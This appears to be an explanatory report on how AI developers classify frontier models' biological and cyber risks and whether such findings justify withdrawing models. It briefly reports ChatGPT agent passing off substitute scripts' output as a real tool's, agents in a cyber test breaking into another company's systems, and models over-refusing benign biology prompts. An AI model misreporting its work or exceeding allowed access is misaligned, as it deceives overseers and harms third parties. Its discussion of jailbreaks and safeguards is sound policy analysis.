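# What developers and governments have concluded about the dangers of deployed frontier AI models, and whether it supports withdrawing them

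## What a risk determination is, and how restricting a model differs from withdrawing it

A risk determination is a formal, published conclusion by an AI developer or a government body about how dangerous an AI model is. Most determinations concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable when released. A model that explains virology to students or finds software flaws for a security team might give the same help to somebody planning an attack, and developers publish determinations to show that they have examined this risk. For example, Anthropic decided in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections against weapons misuse, and OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyberattack ability. Both companies still released the models, which raises the question of whether such findings support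 withdrawing a model or only limiting who can use it and for what.

The companies that build the models issue most risk determinations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit evaluation group METR, compares twelve companies' written policies for judging and containing severe risks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" decide together. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), both government bodies, also test frontier models. Because companies have an interest in how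 their own models are judged, the credibility of their determinations depends heavily on how much of the evidence outsiders can check.

A company can deploy a model in several ways, not all of them public. It can open the model to anyone with an account, or only to users it has vetted. It can run the model solely in-house, where the model may write code or do research with wide access to the company's systems. Or it can publish the model's weights (its numerical parameters) for anyone to download. OpenAI requires an assessment for significant systems that only its own staff will use, and a new one if it releases a model's weights or lets customers train the model further. A company can also give some users more access than others to the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but planned to open its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

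### Capability, safeguards and residual risk

Risk determinations contain findings about what harm a model could help cause, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and how much harm is likely to result. The third depends on the first two and on who tries to misuse the model. Public discussion often confuses these findings.

A capability finding describes what a model could do without safeguards. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

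Safeguards are measures meant to keep the wrong people from using a model's dangerous abilities. They include trained refusals, monitoring, account bans, access checks, security for the weights, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they judge dangerous. Testers attack safeguards to find out how well they work. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in 2025, it aimed them at universal jailbreaks because it was worried about attackers who could get a whole weapons workflow from the model, step by step. It left single facts, such as the formula for sarin, out of scope. Safeguards of every kind can still fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international assessment chaired by the computer scientist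 Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers in late 2025 still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts.

Residual risk is the risk that remains given how well the safeguards work in practice. It depends on the model's abilities and safeguards, but also on how many people try to misuse it, what else they would need (such as a laboratory or materials), and how quickly someone notices. No test measures residual risk directly, so developers argue for an estimate. A classifier that performs well in tests gives no protection where the company has not switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse of this kind.

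GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer can give a model its highest capability rating and still judge the residual risk low enough to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at "Critical", the company's top capability level. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitoring behind the refusals would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve, and real attackers may do better or worse than OpenAI's test prompts. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model two days later.

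The same holds for OpenAI's lower level, "High". In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Refusals, classifiers and identity checks are safeguards the company must add before release, and they don't affect whether a model is High. Two High models could therefore carry very different residual risks if one had several layers of protection and the other were free to download. OpenAI used to re-run capability tests on the safeguarded model, but it called that approach flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately.

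### The two best-known scales

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, date from the first version of its policy in September 2023. The company promised to apply stronger safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability defined in advance. The baseline, ASL-2, included defences against opportunistic theft of the weights and training to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. ASL-3 added real-time classifiers, a search for universal jailbreaks and tighter security, all meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Since October 2024 the levels have referred to sets of safeguards rather than models, so "an ASL-3 model" strictly means a model running under ASL-3 protections. The company never specified most of ASL-4 and above. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous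 than it expected and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The version in effect from July 2026 keeps the ASLs as names for protections already in use. For future abilities, a strong argument that the risk is contained takes the place of a fixed list of controls.

OpenAI's scale has two levels, High and Critical, which the company applies in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Both levels concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. In biology, that is the difference between helping a novice make a known agent and enabling an expert to develop a highly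 dangerous new one. In cyberattack, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human involved. OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions, so High is now the lowest level. High describes a model's abilities, whereas ASL-3 describes the protections applied to it, so levels on the two scales cannot be matched directly.

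### Precaution, uplift and marginal risk

Developers sometimes make a precautionary classification, which means they treat a model as past a threshold because they cannot rule that out, without having shown that it is. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did it with Astra on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. By 1 September, OpenAI had tested further and concluded from demonstrated exploits that Astra had them.

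The doubt has lasted longer in biology. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are too limited to show that it is high. Laboratory trials could in principle settle the matter, but they take so long that stronger models are released before the results are in. A precautionary label is a good reason to add a classifier but a weaker reason to shut a model down, because nobody has shown that the danger exists. However, the lack of proof doesn't show that the model is safe, and where the harm would be irreversible, waiting for proof may be the worse mistake.

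Two comparisons, uplift and marginal risk, help to estimate how dangerous a model is. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. In its work on real misuse, Anthropic (2026) looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's operations. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. A model can give large uplift but add little marginal risk if rival products would have given the same help.

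The thresholds do not determine a model's marginal risk, because their baselines are fixed. OpenAI measures a novice's gain in biology against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses as its baseline a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A model released in late 2026 may cross both thresholds without offering an attacker anything beyond what models from the previous spring already offered.

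Developers stand to gain from that argument, and their policies put conditions on its use. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's policy lets it relax its own safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. This reasoning has some merit, but if every developer relies on it, none will withdraw a model, however high the total risk becomes.

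### From fixing a safeguard to withdrawing a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The list below gives the main options from mild to severe, and adds the repair of safeguards.

| Response | What the developer does | Who loses by it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a safeguard | Trains a classifier on a newly found jailbreak | Users whose harmless requests the classifier now blocks |
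| Banning accounts | Shuts out people it has caught misusing the model | Those people, until they get hold of new accounts |
| Limiting functions | Filters some outputs, caps requests, cuts off web access or further training | Everyone who relied on the function |
| Admitting only verified users | Checks identity or purpose before opening the model, or its riskiest functions | Everyone who fails the check or cannot take it |
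| Suspension | Ends access for everyone, with the intention of restoring it | All users, for a time |
| Permanent withdrawal | Ends access for good, and may destroy the weights | All users |

Measures up to and including limiting access to verified users are restrictions, because the model stays in service. Suspension and permanent withdrawal both count as withdrawal, and they can be far more disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the products customers have built on a model, and that in some industries people could die as a result. Their two historical examples were much less disruptive, because Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before anybody had come to depend on either. The potential disruption was much greater in June 2026, when a government forced Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable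 5 and Mythos 5.

None of this works for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The copies run on other people's machines, where the developer cannot close accounts or filter answers, and users can train the refusals away. Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page but leaves existing copies running. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". Stolen weights pose the same problem, so securing the weights counts as a safeguard. Open-weight models also limit what withdrawing a closed model can achieve. They trailed the leading closed models by less than a year in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so a withdrawal may keep an ability out of circulation for only months, though that may be long enough for defenders to repair a software flaw.

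Companies also retire old models for commercial reasons, when few customers still want them and the chips could serve a newer product. Users lose access, but these retirements are not safety withdrawals because the company has not found that the models pose an unacceptable risk. It usually replaces them with more capable models, so any dangerous abilities remain available.

### Four questions for every finding

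Whether a determination supports withdrawal depends on four questions.

There is no consensus or clear framework for what counts as an "acceptable level" of residual risk (METR, 2025). OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, while Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits justify it, so a model could meet one standard and fail the other.

If a model adds nothing to what is available elsewhere, withdrawing it moves attackers to another product and leaves them as dangerous as before. Determining whether it adds anything requires comparing it with current rivals and open-weight models, because a comparison with a fixed baseline can't show this.

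OpenAI's advisory group is supposed to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which nothing milder than taking a model offline would suffice. Attackers use a leaked model to produce jailbreaks faster than a company can patch them. The company considers limiting access to vetted customers, but realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it takes its model offline until it has rebuilt its defences. Even in these demanding circumstances, the company suspends the model rather than withdrawing it permanently.

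Withdrawing a model that can find software flaws would take that ability away from criminals and from the people who repair the flaws at the same time. The harm to legitimate users depends on how many have built on the model, whether a substitute is available and how much warning they get. A capability test does not measure these facts about customers and markets.

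## Developers' decisions that models may help make biological and chemical weapons

Throughout 2024, the leading developers placed the models they released below the risk levels they considered serious. Anthropic ran all of its models under its baseline protections, ASL-2, and OpenAI rated o1, its first reasoning model, "medium" for weapons risk, one step below High. Both companies changed course in mid-2025, within two months of each other, because they could no longer show that their new models couldn't help somebody build a biological weapon, though neither had found that its model could.

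### Claude Opus 4 and the switch to ASL-3

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses the threshold for ASL-3 if it has "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A basic STEM background is roughly an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic's policy at the time also required the stronger protections for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and Anthropic relied on this clause when it activated the protections in May 2025. Under such a rule, a company must act once it lacks evidence that a model is safe, even if it has no evidence that the model is dangerous.

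Anthropic still had such evidence for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the tasks that testers use as stand-ins for weapons work, so the company decided in advance to launch its next top model under ASL-3, even if nobody had yet shown that this was necessary. It did so partly because it expected to need practice running the protections before they were required, so it might well have made the same decision on weaker test results.

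Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. They gave grounds for concern, but most of the tests could only rule danger out. A model that fails a moderately hard virology test can't be much help to a weapon maker, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it can help, because guiding a novice through months of laboratory work takes more than the ability to pass a test. Tests that could establish the danger are harder to run and usually need human participants.

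Opus 4 began to pass tests of dangerous biological capabilities. Two long virology tasks required the model to use software tools to plan how to acquire a pathogen, including the laboratory protocols. Anthropic had decided that a score under 50% would rule the danger out and that a score over 80% would suggest the model had crossed the danger threshold. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days. They found that it substantially increased risk at some stages of developing a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. In a planning trial, human participants' scores were about 2.5 times as high with the model's help. This was below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as acceptable, but too close for the company to rule out that the model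 had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's different decisions on Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model it released at the same time, depended on judgement as well as the published cut-offs. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, also above the line for ruling danger out, but Anthropic placed it below the threshold and kept it under ASL-2. Anthropic relied on Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7, and on a weaker result in the planning trial. That judgement may well have been right.

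The evidence was also almost entirely about biology, although the threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran no tests of its own for chemical weapons risks and drew on analysis by the British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results. The first ASL-3 classifiers blocked help with biological weapons only.

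Anthropic wrote of Opus 4, "we have not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". It said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the ordinary protections were enough.

The company did rule out the next level, ASL-4, whose threshold concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, for example in designing new weapons. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short tasks in computational biology and on tests of biological creativity, and could not complete the work consistently. Expert testers thought it unlikely to help specialists much with novel threats.

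*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article posted soon after the launch, criticizes this part of the decision. It accuses Anthropic of breaking a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. The accusation is partly right. Anthropic had published a capability threshold for ASL-4, so it could test the model against that, but it had not settled most of the protections that a model past the threshold would need. If Opus 4 had crossed it, the company would have had to devise the safeguards while a finished model waited for release, which the promise was meant to prevent.

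### What ASL-3 switched on

The main deployment measure was a set of classifiers. Anthropic listed which uses of its models were forbidden, which were plainly harmless, and which might be legitimate but came close to weapons work. It generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them to block a narrow class of harmful information. Slower monitoring programs look for harmful content the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find universal jailbreaks, and it works with contractors who watch public forums and black markets for them. When a jailbreak turns up, the company generates many variants and retrains the classifiers on them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

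Anthropic uses more than 100 controls to protect the weights from theft, including a requirement that two people authorise access to them. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. The weights are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, and the company might detect the theft from the odd traffic.

Before launch, Anthropic's testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. The company patched them but expected more. None of these measures took away anyone's access to Opus 4, though a biologist might occasionally run into a false alarm, and Anthropic had to pay for some extra computing.

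Anthropic had left open a return to ASL-2 but never announced one. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the doubt was instead about whether ASL-3 was still enough. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called Anthropic's decision to stay at ASL-3 "non-trivial" and noted that the company was already preparing ASL-4 protections against CBRN weapons.

### OpenAI's High classification

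OpenAI announced its change of position before it had a model that reached High in biology. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, it warned that it expected its coming models to reach that level, though o3 was still below it. OpenAI did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough, but it conceded that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how somebody would make a weapon. It said it might delay a High model's release, limit who could use it, or turn off features, but it did not list withdrawing a model already on the market.

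OpenAI first applied the High label to ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code on the user's behalf. It did so even though its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July, states that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which is the definition of High.

The tests behind the decision gave mixed results. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score. On flawed laboratory protocols, it beat every earlier model but scored below the median scientist with a doctorate. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that it performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that required searching and combining many sources, where it answered four of ten very hard questions and o3 answered an average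 of 1.5. In one exercise, the agent failed to install a biological design tool, wrote substitute scripts, and passed off their output as the tool's.

OpenAI also gave seven outside experts three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could have made even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The High threshold is about novices, and this is fairly weak evidence that the model could help them.

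OpenAI labelled ChatGPT agent High because of the cumulative improvement across its models. Its previous models had been on the cusp of High, and each improvement looked minor in isolation. A company that compares each model only with the one before it may never conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, even when its models are well past it. Considering the improvements together is a sensible way to apply a vague threshold, but it means that the label reflects a policy choice about when to stop debating whether the threshold has been crossed, more than a discovery about ChatGPT agent.

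Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the same words for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. OpenAI kept the High label for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 later that year. It also trained GPT-5 to answer dual-use questions in general terms and leave out operational detail, whereas older models had to either comply or refuse. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating is for cyberattack, not biology.

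### What other developers declared

Google DeepMind came closest to the same position. Its policy defines "critical capability levels" and puts a warning line before each. In the August 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the company reported that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach the warning line for helping actors with few resources make CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind left open whether the model had reached the level itself, and relied on added protections in the meantime.

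xAI, the maker of the Grok models, mostly avoids the question of capability. Its risk management framework of August 2025 set a target for behaviour: a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests. That is a standard for safeguards. A model could meet it and still be extremely dangerous in the hands of somebody who found a jailbreak.

Meta's February 2025 framework commits the company to holding back any model whose risk it rates as high. Meta released Llama 4 two months later, which implied that it rated the model's risk below high. The stakes of that judgement were unusual because Meta published the weights of its Llama models and could not have recalled them.

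Some companies had published very little evidence for classifying their models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers as of July 2025 and lists only Anthropic as having reported a trial of how much a model helps people plan a biological attack. The entry for the other six, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, is "None". If a developer has not tested its model for this danger, the absence of a High label is no reason to think the model safer than Claude or ChatGPT. A policy of withdrawing models because of their developers' own warnings would therefore affect only companies that test their models and publish the results.

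### Known weapons and novel weapons

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1, which resembles the old ASL-3 threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design and deploy a novel agent.

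Anthropic's decisions on CB-1 have stayed precautionary. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as doing so. It also said that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place. This saves effort, but once the classifiers are running, the company has little reason to find out whether it needed them, so a provisional label can last indefinitely.

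Decisions about the CB-2 threshold have been closer. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is a much stronger claim than saying it "cannot rule out" such help, but it concerns a version of the model that the public never had.

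The outcome depended partly on how Anthropic had worded the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms and policies, records that CB-2 used to be about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic introduced the new wording, about replacing world-leading specialists, alongside Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, shortly before the decision on Mythos 5. Anthropic called the change a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the policy changes. A model can help experts a great deal without replacing the best of them, so given what Anthropic believed about Mythos 5, "not crossed" would have been considerably harder to defend under the old wording.

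Anthropic was more confident about Mythos 5.1. It found only modest gains, and weaknesses that a world-class specialist would not have, including poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Two of the expert chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable colleague, while another gave it a score of zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats that model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed little from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the faults that ruled out CB-2 for the earlier model.

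Anthropic also judged Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, to be below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses but a poor judge of which ideas were new. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what number would have changed it.

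The table gives the classifications of Anthropic's recent models and, for comparison, the first ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that have applied for access and passed a check. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way as Opus 5.5. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise build such weapons.

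| Model | Classification | Precautionary or definite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Below the novel-weapons threshold; biology safeguards on Fable | Definite on novel weapons |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Treated as past the known-weapons threshold, below the novel-weapons one | Precautionary on known weapons, definite on novel ones |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | As for Opus 5.5 | As for Opus 5.5 |
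| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | As for Opus 5.5 | As for Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | Limited help to would-be weapon makers | A judgement, with stated uncertainty |
| GPT-5, reasoning model (August 2025) | High | Precautionary |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | At the warning line for CBRN help | Precautionary |

In the table, developers classify a model as at or past a threshold only as a precaution. Their only definite conclusions are that a model has not crossed one.

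### What "cannot rule out" can justify

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends taking precautions against a risk the company is unsure about. It places the danger "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and admits that the company's staff disagree about the size of the risk. But it argues that an engineered virus could spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some practical obstacles. Anthropic therefore applies classifiers to a model whenever it cannot rule out that the model could help attackers.

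This argument for classifiers seems right. Whether it also supports withdrawal depends on the loss each response causes and how much harm is left for withdrawal to prevent. Let *H* be the expected harm from a model without safeguards, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. A safeguard that prevents a fraction *r* of that harm is worth adding if *rH* is greater than *c*, the loss the safeguard causes. Withdrawing the model after that can prevent at most the remaining harm, (1 − *r*)*H*, and less if attackers can switch to another product. If *m* is the share of the remaining harm that attackers could not cause with a substitute, withdrawal is worthwhile only if *m*(1 − *r*)*H* is greater than *C*, the loss withdrawal causes.

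Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers prevent nine-tenths of the harm, that half of the rest would happen anyway with other models, and that withdrawal costs a hundred times as much as the classifiers. Then *H* has to exceed about 1.1*c* to justify the classifiers and 2,000*c* to justify withdrawal, about 1,800 times as much. Somebody who says only that a danger "cannot be ruled out" has given no probability, so we can't tell whether *H* is anywhere near the higher figure.

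*H* may be enormous even if a pandemic is very unlikely, because a pandemic could kill so many people. As an argument for withdrawal, this applies equally to every capable model, including rivals' products and models with downloadable weights, and no test result makes it stronger or weaker. If the argument works, it supports stopping the whole industry and gives no special reason to withdraw the one model whose developer was honest about its doubts.

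The case against withdrawal is weakest at *r*, because developers have not proved that their safeguards are nine-tenths effective. With the classifiers off (*r* at zero) and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for withdrawal falls to a tenth of its previous level. That is still far above the threshold for adding a classifier, and the obvious remedy is to turn the classifier on. But suspending the model could be reasonable if a developer had good reason to think it dangerous, had lost control of its safeguards and could not quickly restore them. Anthropic's belief about Mythos 5 without safeguards would then support suspension much more strongly than its doubts about Opus 4 could. The case would rest on evidence that the safeguards had failed, which a capability classification does not provide.

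A developer can keep classifiers running for years while a doubt remains unresolved, and Anthropic has run its classifiers on this basis since May 2025. But a temporary suspension needs some finding that would end it. If the tests are too weak to settle the doubt, the company cannot say when customers will get the model back, and the suspension becomes permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

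Restricting a model disrupts legitimate use less than withdrawing it, but it still causes some disruption, and the original claim that ASL-3 would affect only a narrow range of traffic looks optimistic for the models of 2026. Anthropic applied wider biology safeguards to Fable 5, covering legitimate research that could also help someone make a weapon. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August 2026 that the company had cut the number of blocks by about 85% because so many of them affected harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

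SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) provides an outside measurement. SecureBio regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 expert-written prompts, ranging from harmless to potentially catastrophic. In early November, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, which still left more than four in ten unanswered. Many of the prompts are close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, and ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. But for a working virologist, a model this cautious may be little more useful than a withdrawn one. Verified access is meant for such people, and how well it serves them matters as much as the classifier's error rate. Still, Anthropic was able to loosen an overly strict filter in August, and everybody else kept the model in the meantime.

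### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

In all of these cases, the developer set the threshold, chose the tests and decided whether its own model had crossed it. Mowshowitz calls the result "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and the company then decides whether they have gone up enough. He thinks most of the decisions have been good, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

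*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an assessment of the public evidence by outside researchers, criticizes Anthropic's reasoning in more detail. The researchers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they object that this conclusion depends heavily on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom covered chemical weapons. In an automated test of RNA design, Anthropic allowed the model about $50 worth of computing, while the human participants it was compared with had two to three hours of highly paid time. The researchers estimate that the humans had between two and ten times the resources, so the test may have understated the model's abilities. They were most troubled that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outside testers access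 for other risks.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether the tests behind the Opus 4 decision measure the right thing, however carefully a company runs them. Anthropic largely concedes the point. It wrote in the Opus 4 system card that it was unsure how help measured in a test translates into real-world help, and that it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theory.

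The companies can answer some of these criticisms. Anthropic keeps certain thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, but it shares its full assessment of a model like Opus 4 with the outside partners who test it. It says external testers' findings contribute to its determinations. At OpenAI, a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Both companies can also point out that in 2025 they gave their own models higher risk classifications without proof that the models were that dangerous, which a firm seeking only permission to sell would be unlikely to do.

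That last point has some force, but the companies gave up little by applying the labels. ASL-3 and High committed them to classifiers, monitoring and better security, and they began selling the models the same day. Nobody has yet seen how a developer would judge its own tests if an honest reading meant withdrawing a profitable model. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold shortly before its hardest decision. The old text was vague and the company tightened its safeguards anyway, so the rewording doesn't prove bad faith, but it does show that the same people can change a threshold and decide whether their model meets it. That is tolerable when they are deciding whether to add a filter, but someone with less at stake should decide whether a model stays available after its safeguards have failed.

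## Developers' decisions that models can carry out serious cyberattacks

Developers have stronger evidence of danger in cybersecurity than in biology, where they have treated their models as dangerous because they could not rule the danger out. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical only after the model had found unknown flaws in widely used software and written working attacks on them without human guidance. OpenAI announced the classification on 1 September 2026 and released the model to the public two days later.

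### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI defines both levels partly by a model's ability to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The most dangerous exploits use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

A model counts as High if it can develop zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems or, in the words of Particle News, "assist stealthy enterprise intrusions". OpenAI began preparing for this level in December 2025, saying in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it would plan as though every new model might reach it. Its models' scores on "capture the flag" exercises, where the player breaks into a practice system, had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

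GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI labelled High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could automate an attack from start to finish, and applied the label as a precaution. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed a month later, and AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes it as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for this level. By July, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including Luna, the cheapest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

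Critical is much more demanding. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every level of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, with no human involved.
- It can invent and carry out a complete new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

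Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI's precautionary announcement of 7 August was preliminary and did not classify Astra. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, including during training. It had reason to worry about risks inside its own laboratory, because agents taking a cyber test had broken into another company's systems that summer in the Hugging Face incident.

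OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence that the company then gathered. One automated test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how close the model gets to running its own code on the target. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The test combines five attempts at each flaw, so a perfect score doesn't mean that every attempt succeeded.

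OpenAI doubted this result because the flaws were already public and Astra may have learned about them in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then recalled and used a different published flaw.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less text. It also found and used two unpublished flaws (zero-days) that nobody had planned to include. These are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised them. OpenAI measured these results with the wider access it gives to vetted defenders, so they do not show what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

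Other tests gave similar results. Astra solved 99.2% of reverse-engineering problems within four tries, and Sol solved 68.7%. The problems required working out how programs function without seeing their source code. OpenAI drew them from privately written software so that the models would not have seen it in training. Astra also broke into ten of 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, while Sol broke into one.

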